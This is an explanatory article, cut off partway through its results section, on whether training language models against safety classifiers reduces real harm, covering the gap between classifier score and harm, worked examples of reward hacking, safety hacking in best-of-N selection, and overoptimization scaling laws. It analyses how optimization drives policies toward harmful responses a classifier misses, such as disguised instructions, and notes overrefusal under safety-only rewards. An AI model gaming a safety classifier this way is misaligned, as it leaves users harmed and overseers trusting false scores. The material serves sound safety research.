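# Does Training a Model Against a Safety Classifier Make It Safer? The Gap Between Score and Harm, and What Statistical Bounds Can Guarantee

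## What does it mean to train a model against a safety classifier?

Training a language model against a safety classifier means adjusting the model so that a second model scores its responses as less harmful. The language model responds to prompts, and the safety classifier, also called a guard model, a safety judge or a cost model, gives each response a score for how harmful it is. A training algorithm then makes responses with low harm scores more frequent. Developers use a classifier because it would be too expensive to have a careful person judge the harm of every response produced during training.

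Training against a safety classifier optimizes the classifier's score, which is a different quantity from harm. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety and found across them that a safety metric or reward signal can improve while the property it is meant to track remains uncertain.

### Policy, reward and penalty

A language model gives every possible response to a prompt a probability, then samples one according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, where a system improves through trial and a numerical reward, researchers call such a rule for choosing outputs a policy. The base policy is the model before safety training, usually after it has learned to follow instructions.

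In each training step, the algorithm draws some prompts, samples several responses to each from the current model, and assigns every response a reward. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that responses with a higher reward than others to the same prompt become more probable and the rest less probable. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) trained two open models of seven and eight billion parameters in this way, with 32 prompts per step, 8 responses per prompt and 300 steps. Because the algorithm learns only from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, it learns nothing from a prompt whose eight responses all earn the same reward.

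The best-known form of this procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model fitted to human preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls such a reward "at best a proxy objective, requiring regularization". Regularization here mostly means a penalty for moving away from the base policy. With π for the policy in training, π₀ for the base policy, x for a prompt, y for a response and r for the reward, the algorithm tries to maximise

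average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over responses from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical. A response that has become ten times as likely contributes log 10, or about 2.3, each time it appears. The coefficient β sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. The penalty exists because reward models are unreliable on unfamiliar text. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that staying close to the starting policy keeps responses within the range that the reward model can score properly.

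The objective has an exact solution. The best policy is the base policy tilted toward high reward, a result that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states as a theorem:

π*(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

A response with zero probability under the base policy keeps zero probability, so the ideal solution only reweights what the base policy could already write. The amount of reweighting depends strongly on β. If one response earns 0.1 more reward than another, their relative odds change by a factor of e, about 2.7, at β = 0.1, and by a factor of e^100 at β = 0.001. Lee and colleagues used 0.001 in their main setting, as did Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes a Chinese reasoning model. In the ideal solution, a penalty that small hardly restrains the policy, so real runs probably stay near the base policy in large part because they stop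 early. Guo, Yang and colleagues used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage, because longer training on them may lead to reward hacking, where the policy gains reward by exploiting the reward model's errors.

### Where the score comes from

Developers train safety classifiers on two kinds of data. The simpler kind is a set of individually labelled responses. For DeepSeek-R1's safety reward model, Guo and colleagues assembled 106,000 prompts with model-written responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. The Qwen Team trained the guard models in its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) on over 1.19 million examples. People labelled only part of that data. Larger Qwen models voted on the remaining labels, and the team checked the votes against a small human-labelled set. So some of a classifier's errors may come from the models that labelled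 its data, before any policy is trained against it.

The other kind of data is the preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the more harmful one. The usual model for such pairs, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each response a score s and sets the probability that annotators find y more harmful than y′ at σ(s(y) − s(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding five points to every score would fit the data equally well, and no particular value marks the border between safe and unsafe. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) set the border at zero by collecting both kinds of data. Their annotators ranked pairs and also checked each response against 14 categories of harm, and the training objective pushed scores above zero for harmful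 responses and below zero for harmless ones.

After this, the classifier replaces the annotators because training produces so many responses. A run in the study by Lee and colleagues produces 300 × 32 × 8 = 76,800 responses, and scoring them with the commercial judge cost about two US dollars. For the study's human audit, two annotators labelled 200 responses. Annotators also could not label the training responses in advance, because the policy writes them during training, after all the earlier steps have changed it.

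### Filter, constraint and reward

A trained classifier can serve as a filter. One version of Qwen3Guard scores a response token by token as the assistant writes it, and the surrounding software can interrupt the conversation. Filtering doesn't change the policy, so if the classifier misses one in ten of the policy's harmful responses, it will keep missing about one in ten as long as the users and their prompts stay the same.

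The classifier's score can also serve as a constraint. Dai and colleagues trained a model to maximize a separate helpfulness reward while keeping its average cost score below a limit. They would have preferred to limit the score of every response, but found that hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. The algorithm subtracts the cost score, multiplied by a weight λ, from the helpfulness reward. It raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it once the average falls below. The policy is therefore still trained against the cost model, but with less pressure once the constraint is met. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) kept this design and added a final safety test on data held back from training.

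The third use, and the main subject here, makes the classifier's score the reward. Lee and colleagues rewarded the policy with one minus the judge's probability of harm. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a similar reward, the probability a guard model gives to the word "safe" versus "unsafe". In one experiment, the Qwen Team used a binary reward of 1 for safe and 0 for anything else. The policy now adapts to the classifier throughout training, including to its errors, so an error rate measured on the base policy's responses may no longer hold. A safety reward also doesn't measure usefulness. When the Qwen Team used the binary reward alone, the model came to refuse almost every prompt in a test set made up largely of harmful requests. Developers usually add a helpfulness term for that reason.

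### Harm, score and the gap between them

Let h(x, y) be 1 if response y to prompt x is truly harmful and 0 if it is not. Let c(x, y), between 0 and 1, be the classifier's harm score, so that the reward is r = 1 − c. For any policy, averaging over prompts and over the policy's responses gives three numbers:

- H, the true harm rate, is the average of h.
- C, the proxy harm score, is the average of c.
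- D = H − C is the proxy-target gap.

People disagree about what is harmful, so "truly harmful" needs a standard. The Qwen Team's classifier, for example, has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or application. H therefore means harm according to a stated rule, such as the majority verdict of annotators who apply one written policy. A different rule can give the same model a different H and a different gap.

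*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) defines a "safety gap" for AI agents as the visible reward a policy collects minus its performance on a hidden measure of true safety. If visible reward is 1 − c and true safety is 1 − h, the gap is (1 − C) − (1 − H) = H − C, which is D.

Now compare the base policy, with subscript 0, and the trained policy, with subscript 1. Since H = C + D holds for each of them, subtraction gives

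H₁ − H₀ = (C₁ − C₀) + (D₁ − D₀).

The change in harm equals the change in score plus the change in the gap, so harm falls exactly when the score falls by more than the gap rises. Suppose the base policy has harm H = 10%, score C = 6% and gap D = 4%, and training lowers C to 2%. If the gap stays at 4%, harm falls to 6%, a drop of four points that matches the drop in the score. If the gap grows to 7%, harm falls by only one point, to 9%. If the gap grows to 9%, harm rises to 11% despite the lower score.

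The identity follows from the definitions, so it holds for any classifier. It shows that the comparison depends on the gap drift, D₁ − D₀, which cannot be measured from classifier scores alone. A large gap cancels out if it stays constant. Having no gap on the base policy offers no protection by itself, because a gap can open during training. Constrained training has the same weakness, because a guarantee that C is at most some limit τ only guarantees that H is at most τ + D.

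### Caught harm and passed harm

A second way of splitting H shows where the drift can come from. Choose a threshold on the score, and let the classifier flag every response above it and pass every response below it. Every harmful response then falls on one side or the other, so

H = caught harm + passed harm.

For a classifier that returns only 0 or 1, the score also splits into two parts, C = caught harm + false alarms, where a false alarm is a harmless response that the classifier flags. Subtracting C from total harm, which is caught harm + passed harm, gives D = passed harm − false alarms. A classifier with many misses and equally many false alarms therefore has D = 0, so an average gap of zero is not a reliable sign of full alignment, although Gallego treats a zero gap as one.

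C does not include passed harm. Training that lowers C acts directly only on caught harm and false alarms, and a harmful response that passes gets the same full reward as a harmless one that passes. A graded score helps only a little, because a harmful response with c = 0.02 already gets a reward of 0.98, and replacing it with a harmless one would raise the reward by at most 0.02.

Suppose the base policy gives 1,000 responses to a single prompt. The classifier flags 80, all of them harmful, and passes 920, of which 20 are harmful. With a 0/1 reward and a very small β, the ideal trained policy (the tilted policy from earlier) drops the flagged responses and scales up all the others equally. Total harm falls from 10% to 20/920, about 2.2%. But passed harm rises slightly, from 2.0% to 2.2%, and now makes up all the remaining harm instead of a fifth of the total. Lee and colleagues track the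 amount of passed harm and its share of all harm separately. The share tends to rise whenever training removes caught harm faster than passed harm, so a rising share is compatible with a much safer model, and a rising amount is more worrying.

Real training does not change the probability of every response that passes the classifier by the same factor. Because all responses depend on the same parameters, a model that learns to refuse a type of request may produce fewer of the harmful responses the classifier misses, as well as fewer of those it catches. It may instead shift toward the kinds of harmful responses the classifier misses.

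### Two errors that behave differently

So far H, C and D have been exact averages over everything a policy might write. In practice people estimate them from samples, which adds a different kind of error, called sampling error. Suppose the classifier flags 50 of 1,000 responses from a trained policy, for a measured C of 5%. Chance would typically shift that figure by about 0.7 percentage points from one sample to the next. With 100,000 responses, the shift would fall to about 0.07 points. Concentration inequalities, which are theorems about how far a sample average can lie from the true average, bound this kind of error.

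Suppose people then label another 100 responses from the same policy. The classifier flags 4 of them, and the annotators mark those 4 and 3 others as harmful. The classifier therefore misses harm in about 3% of responses. Scoring 100,000 or ten million responses would give a more precise value of C, but C would still be about three percentage points below the harm rate.

Adding the three-point gap found in the labeled sample to the 5% from the large sample gives a corrected estimate of 8% for H. This method is called prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that its estimate is right on average whatever the sizes of the two samples, provided the responses people label are chosen at random. The sampling error here is about 1.8 points, nearly all of it from the 100 labels. The labels alone would have given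 an estimate of 7% with an error of about 2.6 points, so using the classifier's scores as well reduces the error.

However, the correction applies only to the version of the model that wrote those 100 responses, whose gap was three points. After another few hundred training steps against the same classifier, the model writes different responses, and the old labels no longer measure its gap.

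## How can the safety score improve while harm rises?

A safety score can improve while harm rises if the classifier scores some harmful responses higher than safe ones. Early in training, the policy mostly learns to avoid the harmful responses that the classifier catches, so the score and the true harm rate improve together. Once those responses are nearly gone, the policy can raise its score further only by replacing safe responses with harmful ones that score higher.

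### A worked example with three responses

Suppose a policy can respond to a dangerous request in three ways. The base policy refuses with probability 0.70, gives an overtly harmful answer with probability 0.28, and gives a harmful answer that the classifier misses, such as instructions wrapped in a short story, with probability 0.02. The classifier's harm score c is 0.03 for a refusal, 0.95 for an overt answer and 0 for a missed one, so the rewards 1 − c are 0.97, 0.05 and 1.00. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier is wrong only about the missed answers, so it is 98% accurate on the base policy's responses.

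The earlier formula for the ideal trained policy π*, with weights π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β), has a short proof. If Z is the sum of these weights, then r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z, and putting this into the training objective turns it into

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The policy does not affect the first term, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π*. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this exponential form to the Gibbs distribution of statistical physics and to control theory, and notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

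We can calculate the harm rate at a given β from the ratio of each type of harmful response to refusals. At β = 0.1, there are (0.28/0.70) · exp(−0.92/0.1) ≈ 0.00004 overt answers and (0.02/0.70) · exp(0.03/0.1) ≈ 0.0386 missed answers per refusal. The harm rate is therefore 0.0386/1.0386, or about 0.037. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

| Policy | Refusals | Overt harm | Missed harm | Mean reward | True harm rate H | Gap D |
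|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.700 | 0.280 | 0.020 | 0.713 | 0.300 | 0.013 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.963 | 0.000 | 0.037 | 0.971 | 0.037 | 0.008 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.635 | 0.000 | 0.365 | 0.981 | 0.365 | 0.346 |
| β = 0.005 | 0.080 | 0.000 | 0.920 | 0.998 | 0.920 | 0.918 |

Mean reward rises with each row, but harm falls to about an eighth of its starting level and then climbs to three times the starting level. Harm is lowest, at 3.4%, when β is about 0.16, and it passes 30% again when β is about 0.011. At β = 0.001, the small value mentioned earlier, the ideal policy would refuse about three times in a trillion, though real runs stop far short of that policy.

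Harm falls before it rises because the two reward differences have very different sizes. A refusal gets 0.92 more reward than an overt answer, while a missed answer gets only 0.03 more than a refusal. At β = 0.1, the larger difference removes nearly all overt answers, but the smaller one multiplies the odds of a missed answer over a refusal by only 1.35. At β = 0.005, the smaller difference multiplies those odds by e⁶, about 400.

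A developer who audited the policy at β = 0.1 would see no early warning in the gap D, which shrinks from 0.013 to 0.008 in the first stage. The classifier's average would be closer to the truth than before training. But between the base policy and β = 0.01, the harm score C falls by 26.8 percentage points while the gap grows by 33.3, so harm rises by 6.5 points.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) distinguishes four patterns that true quality can follow as optimization gets stronger: it can improve throughout, improve then decline, decline then improve, or decline throughout. The table shows the second pattern, and the paper calls the best point on such a curve the hacking threshold. If the base policy had no overt harm, quality would decline throughout. For example, if it refused with probability 0.98 and gave missed answers with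 probability 0.02, harm would already be 29% at β = 0.01. A model that is already fairly safe may therefore have more to lose from further training against the same classifier.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that allows at most one turning point. The three-response example fits the theorem, but the theorem can fail when harmful and safe responses alternate in rank. Suppose the missed answers scored 0.995 and one response in a million was an exceptionally good refusal that scored 1.00. As β went to zero, harm would fall, rise almost to 100%, and fall again, which makes two turning points.

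### Missed harm has to outrank safe responses

If only the reward for missed answers changes, to 0.97, the same as for refusals, the classifier misses as much harm as before and is still 98% accurate. But harm now falls to 0.02/0.72, about 2.8%, and stays there however small β becomes, because equal rewards leave the ratio of missed answers to refusals unchanged. If missed answers instead earn 0.94, slightly less than refusals, harm falls toward zero as β shrinks, reaching 0.14% at β = 0.01. The classifier still misses these answers, since c = 0.06 is far below any sensible threshold.

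A difference of a few hundredths in the score thus decides whether harm ends near 100%, at 2.8% or near zero, and accuracy is the same in all three cases. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, gives the general rule. For any two outputs y and y′ of the ideal policy,

π*(y) / π*(y′) = [π₀(y) / π₀(y′)] · exp((r(y) − r(y′)) / β).

Only the difference in reward matters, so hacking requires a pair of responses that the reward puts in the wrong order. Adding a constant to every score therefore does no damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a reward equal to the true one plus a constant, which is wrong about every response but still ranks them all correctly.

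Ties in score are common. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators as compressing many different behaviours into one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may receive the same reward. A tie doesn't favour the harmful response, so ties alone don't explain the survey's claim that optimization pushes policies into an evaluator's blind spots. The harmful response would also need some advantage, such as scoring slightly higher or being easier to learn.

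Ranking errors among the highest-scoring responses do the most damage to the trained policy. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) orders the base policy's responses by proxy reward, from u = 0 (lowest) to u = 1 (highest), and assumes that rewards are spread evenly over this range. The ideal policy then gives a response at position u a weight of exp(u/β). At β = 0.1, about 63% of the trained policy's responses come from the top tenth of the base policy's. The paper calculates what happens when the proxy reverses the true order within one part of the range. If it reverses the top, quality looks acceptable while the policy stays close to the base policy, then collapses as the policy moves further away. If the proxy ranks only the top 10% correctly and misgrades everything else, quality still approaches the best achievable at moderate KL divergence. A safety classifier that confuses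 bad answers with terrible ones is therefore much less dangerous than one that confuses refusals with well-disguised harm.

Making the missed harm rare helps less than one might expect. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a policy with one good output and a set of bad ones. The bad outputs have total probability ε, and the automated judge rates each of them γ above the good one. On samples from the base policy the judge's mean squared error is of order ε, which looks excellent when ε is small. Yet the bad outputs take over more than half of the ideal policy once β falls below

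γ / log((1 − ε)/ε).

For the refusals and missed answers in the example, this threshold on β is 0.03/log 35, or about 0.0084. If the missed answers were a thousand times rarer, it would fall by only about a factor of three, to 0.0029, because it depends on the logarithm of their rarity.

Auditors can also miss bad outputs because they are rare. In the same model, people label some outputs and correct the judge on only those outputs before training begins. Suppose 100 distinct bad outputs together make up 1% of the base policy's responses. With 95% probability, about 7,100 labels on base-policy samples still leave some bad outputs uncorrected, and strong optimization then finds them. About 1,540 labels are enough if the samples come from a distribution that gives extra weight to outputs that some plausible reward would favour, which Dandapanthula and colleagues call an envelope.

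The effect of a scorer's error also depends on how often the base policy produces the outputs it overrates. Wahi calculates the effect of two faulty scorers on a policy with five possible outputs. The first overrates two rare, poor outputs, and average true quality rises from 0.31 to 0.67 and then drops to 0.40 at β = 0.05. The second overrates a worthless output that the base policy already gives half the time, and quality declines from the start.

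All the rewards here lie between 0 and 1, which rules out the failure described in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). That paper shows that if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, so that the probability of an overestimate falls more slowly than exponentially with its size, a policy can get a very high reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model and no gain in true quality. With bounded rewards, harm still reaches 92% in the table.

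### Which errors attract probability during training?

In practice, training stops before reaching the ideal policy, so some errors in the reward have almost no effect on the result. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward errors by their effect under policy gradient, the general name for the kind of training step described earlier.

They study a simple policy in which every output y has a feature vector φ(y) and a logit, the number that the softmax function turns into a probability. Let V be the policy's current mean reward and A(y) = r(y) − V the advantage of y. With exact gradients and very small steps, the logit of y changes at the rate

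π(y) · A(y) · ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z) · A(z) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩,

where the sum runs over all other outputs z. The first term is the push an output gives itself, and it is strong only if the output is both better than average and reasonably probable. The sum adds the pushes from other outputs, in proportion to how similar their features are.

So a wrong reward usually does no damage if it is below the policy's starting average. In the three-response example, that average is 0.713. If the classifier gave the overt answers 0.40 instead of 0.05, they would still lose probability, but more slowly. Shang and colleagues classify such errors as benign. The exception is a response that should have received a top reward, because training then makes it less likely instead of more likely.

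A wrong reward is also benign if the misjudged output is improbable enough at the start of training. The theorem behind this result shows that policies trained on the true and faulty rewards stay close for a training time T if the initial probability of the misjudged outputs is below a threshold, which shrinks exponentially as T grows. The guarantee therefore covers a run of fixed length but not the limit of endless training that the ideal policy describes, so it does not contradict the example.

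Putting the example's numbers into the equation shows how large the protection can be. If the feature vectors have length one and there is no similarity between those of the three kinds of response, the logit of refusals initially rises at a rate of 0.70 × (0.97 − 0.713) ≈ 0.18, and the logit of missed answers at 0.02 × (1.00 − 0.713) ≈ 0.006. The logit of refusals rises about 31 times as fast despite their lower reward, and the share of missed answers shrinks at first, whereas in the ideal policy it grows at every β. Shang and colleagues prove that policy gradient can stall around a probable output of mediocre reward for an arbitrarily long time if the output with the best reward starts out rare enough. They present this as an obstacle, but here the mediocre output is the refusal and the best one is missed harm, so the stall keeps the policy safe.

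Similarity between missed and overt answers can add to this protection. Overt answers have a large negative advantage, so they initially push down the logit of any similar response. In the example, an inner product of just 0.031 between the features of overt and missed answers is enough to cancel the missed answers' own upward push. This is one way a model may unlearn missed harm while it unlearns caught harm. If missed answers have more in common with refusals, perhaps in tone, the similarity pushes their logit up instead.

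Practical algorithms can weaken the protection. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of rewards among the responses to the same prompt. In a group of seven refusals and one missed answer, the missed answer has an advantage of about 2.6, whether its reward exceeds theirs by 0.03 or by 0.3. Shang and colleagues' theory also leaves out sampled responses, multiple prompts and deep networks, all of which are part of real training. The calculation above therefore helps explain why a run might not reach the bad optimum, but it can't be used to predict how long a particular run will stay safe.

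Two kinds of reward error are harmful in this classification. A bad output with a higher reward than the best output can lead to reward hacking, as in the example. A bad output with a middling reward can slow training if it is more probable than the best output, because the policy first learns to favor it. An error can also be beneficial. If true quality includes usefulness, a flat refusal is mediocre and a safe, informative answer is better. A reward that scores flat refusals too low could then speed up training by keeping the policy from settling on them.

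Shang and colleagues used the classification to improve the usual accuracy test for reward models. Their version ignores a misranking if every inferior output scores below the policy's current average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and treated another reward model's scores as the true reward. The modified accuracy usually predicted the outcome of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the improvement in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. So far, knowing which errors are harmless in theory has given only a weak test of whether a reward model is safe to train against.

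### Safety hacking in best-of-N selection

Developers can also optimize against a score without training. In best-of-N selection, the model samples N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. If the classifier of the example did the selecting, the system would return a missed answer whenever the sample contained one, and an overt answer only when all N responses were overt. The harm rate would be

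1 − 0.98^N + 0.28^N.

This falls from 30% at N = 1 to 8% at N = 3, is back above 30% at N = 18, and reaches 87% at N = 100.

Many systems use a safety classifier to remove responses it considers unsafe and a separate reward model to pick the best of the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies this arrangement and uses the term safety hacking for the selection of a response that passes the classifier but is unsafe. Because selection maximizes the reward and uses the safety score only as a filter, the results do not directly measure what happens when the safety score is itself the target. They show that unsafe responses the filter misses can be selected more often under a reward that doesn't favor safe responses.

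For a reward cutoff t, let S(t) be the probability that a single sampled response is safe, passes the filter and has a reward above t. Let P(t) be the same probability for passed harm. The system certainly returns a harmful response if no safe response that passes exceeds t and at least one harmful one does. Hence, for every t,

probability of safety hacking ≥ (1 − S(t))^N − (1 − S(t) − P(t))^N.

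The system certainly avoids safety hacking if some safe response that passes exceeds t and no harmful one does, which gives an upper bound for every t:

probability of safety hacking ≤ 1 − (1 − P(t))^N + (1 − P(t) − S(t))^N.

The bounds depend on how often safe and harmful responses reach very high rewards. Suppose 1% of all samples are passed harm with a reward that no safe response ever reaches. With the cutoff at that level, S = 0 and P = 0.01, and the probability of safety hacking is at least 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500. More generally, this probability goes to one if a cutoff can be chosen for each N so that N · S goes to zero and N · P goes to infinity as N grows. The harmful responses can be rare and have a low average reward, as long as they far outnumber safe ones at the highest rewards.

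High average accuracy does not prevent safety hacking. In a corollary, Wachi and colleagues construct a case with two outputs, one of which is harmful, passes the classifier, and has probability ε. The classifier's score is wrong by b, the passing threshold, on that output and exactly right on the other, so its root-mean-square error is b√ε. The reward model's error is also proportional to √ε. With N samples, safety hacking still occurs with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N, and log(1/δ)/ε samples are enough to make that probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.001 and b = 0.95, the classifier's error is 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and about 4,600 samples bring the failure probability to 99%. For any fixed error above zero, some N of order 1/ε makes failure nearly certain.

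Wachi and colleagues illustrate the effect in a toy simulation. Of the sampled responses, 39% are safe and pass, 1% are harmful and pass, and 60% are correctly rejected. The harmful responses that pass have a true reward of 0.2, against 0.8 for the safe ones, but the reward model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 1.0, against 0.2. As the number of samples N grows from 1 to 8,192, the rate of safety hacking rises from 0.023 to 0.9996, and the average true reward of the selected response falls from 0.79 to 0.20. When the system picks at random among the responses that pass, the rate stays near its starting value, so the increase comes from ranking by reward and not from drawing more samples alone.

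The effect is much smaller with real language models. For each of 714 harmful test prompts, Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and ranked those that passed with Beaver, the helpfulness reward model released with Safe RLHF. They used a separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark to label which responses were unsafe. Among selections where at least one response passed the filter, the rate of safety hacking rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. When they ranked the same responses with Skywork-Reward-V2 instead, the rate fell to 6.8%.

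The responses, filter and harm labels were identical, so the difference comes from how the reward models ranked the responses. At N = 256, no safe response passed the filter in about 1.6% of cases, so either reward model would select a harmful one. In the other hacked cases, a harmful response ranked above at least one safe response that had passed the filter. This happened in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. Beaver's rate is probably higher because Dai and colleagues trained it to score helpfulness separately from safety, so an answer that complies with a harmful request can score higher than a refusal.

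These figures depend on HarmBench's classifier, which also makes errors, and on the filter's particular weaknesses. With ShieldGemma, a classifier from Google, safety hacking also increased with N, but by less. The favourable result with Skywork holds only up to N = 256 and doesn't cover the extreme tail that determines the outcome at larger N. Wachi and colleagues also bound safety hacking for policies that stay close to the filtered base policy in chi-squared divergence, but such policies keep the harm that the filter let through. The theory assumes independent samples from a fixed model, whereas training changes the model in response to earlier scores and might amplify the filter's misses more.

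### The overoptimization scaling laws

Researchers had measured the rise and fall of true quality before these theories appeared. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far one can optimize against a learned reward before doing so stops helping. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

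The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b for constants that differ between the two methods, the gain in gold score followed

- d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n selection, and
- d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning.

For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. The divergence itself is log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the gain peaked later and higher. Larger policies gained less from optimization, but their gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at a given divergence,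 although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

Gao and colleagues also considered why the gold score falls. Suppose true rewards are normally distributed and the proxy's error is independent noise that is either bounded or normally distributed. Selecting for a higher proxy score would then still raise the true reward, but by less than the increase in the proxy score. For the true reward to fall, errors must be concentrated among the highest-scoring responses, as in the three-response example, where the only harmful error is at the top of the ranking. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the gold score to the policy producing text outside the range the proxy was trained on, where features such as length no longer indicate quality.

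The 2022 laws left open how the result depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply that part. In their model every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a given response suits a given prompt with probability p. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can gain more than

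σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The bound combines two limits. First, a policy that moves by K can gain at most σ√(2K), however much information it has. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others. The best of m normal draws exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log m), so the number of compared responses also limits the gain. Aouad and colleagues construct comparisons and a proxy that achieve a gain of this order. They conclude that K should grow in step with log(pM), because a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

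The test of the formula used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gold score, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The fits for √(log M) and log M differed clearly only for the larger proxies. The results were similar with noisy labels and when exponential tilting replaced best-of-N. Under either formula, the best achievable gold score rises slowly with more data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) by only 40%.

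Neither study used human judgments of harm, and both describe average reward over many prompts, which blends many kinds of error into a smooth curve. Gao and colleagues expected their laws to fail for models that could deliberately manipulate a reward model, which the GPT-3 models they tested could not do. A safety classifier with one systematic blind spot could also depart from the curve. For 300,000 comparisons, log M is about 12.6, which suggests a large KL budget if most comparisons are relevant to each prompt. But in the three-response example, the policy with 92% harm has a KL divergence of only 3.35 from the base policy, about the same as best-of-n with n = 77.

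## What happened when safety classifiers were used as rewards?

Policies trained against a safety classifier have usually become safer according to other classifiers as well. Passed harm, which the training classifier misses, tends to make up a larger share of the remaining harm, and in a few runs the total amount of it grew. Many of the policies also became less helpful or refused more harmless requests. People judged the responses in only a few experiments, so much of the evidence comes from comparing one classifier with another.

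### Tracking passed harm through training

Lee and colleagues tracked passed harm throughout training under six versions of the reward. Their main judge, Jev, is a commercial classifier that gives a probability for a fixed yes/no question, here whether a response meaningfully helps cause harm to people, property or society. They trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for 300 steps with GRPO, which compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt.

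Of the 12,000 training prompts, 40% were harmful requests, 30% were borderline prompts and 30% were ordinary instructions. For the borderline prompts and ordinary instructions, the reward was one minus the probability that the policy had refused, so the policy could not get full reward by refusing everything.

To measure passed harm, the study used two reference judges that did not contribute to the reward: Qwen3Guard, the primary reference, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. A response counts as passed harm if a reference judge labels it harmful and Jev gives it a harm probability of at most 0.07. This definition excludes harmful responses that Jev passes with a harm probability above 0.07. Lee and colleagues compared the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299, so their starting figures describe a policy that had already begun to change.

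The table shows results for Llama, with two runs per reward. Passed harm is a percentage of all responses to harmful requests. The last column gives the percentage of 300 HarmBench requests that the final model answered harmfully. The base policy answered 28.7% of them harmfully.

| Reward on harmful requests | Passed harm (Qwen3Guard) | Passed harm (gpt-oss) | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 1.48 → 0.54, 1.74 → 1.30 | 0.70 → 0.44, 1.12 → 0.72 | 4.0, 15.3 |
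| The same, plus a helpfulness reward on other prompts | 1.25 → 0.47, 1.43 → 0.47 | 0.45 → 0.41, 0.84 → 0.45 | 1.7, 3.3 |
| Jev's probability, rounded to 0 or 1 | 2.41 → 3.93, 2.00 → 3.74 | 1.42 → 1.98, 1.49 → 2.16 | 16.3, 16.7 |
| Jev's probability, with GPT-4o mini deciding uncertain cases | 1.58 → 2.59, 1.65 → 2.27 | 1.03 → 1.11, 0.92 → 1.19 | 2.3, 9.7 |
| GPT-4o mini's yes/no verdict | 1.67 → 2.71, 2.17 → 2.60 | 1.03 → 1.17, 1.41 → 1.29 | 6.0, 7.7 |
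| WildGuard's probability | 0.27 → 0.21, 0.16 → 0.21 | 0.95 → 2.01, 1.18 → 1.54 | 4.0, 6.3 |

### Under the probability reward, passed harm fell

Eleven runs across both models used Jev's probability as the reward, with or without the helpfulness term. These include some extra runs with different training settings. Passed harm fell in all 11 runs by Qwen3Guard's labels, and the fall was statistically significant in 7. It fell in 10 runs by gpt-oss's labels.

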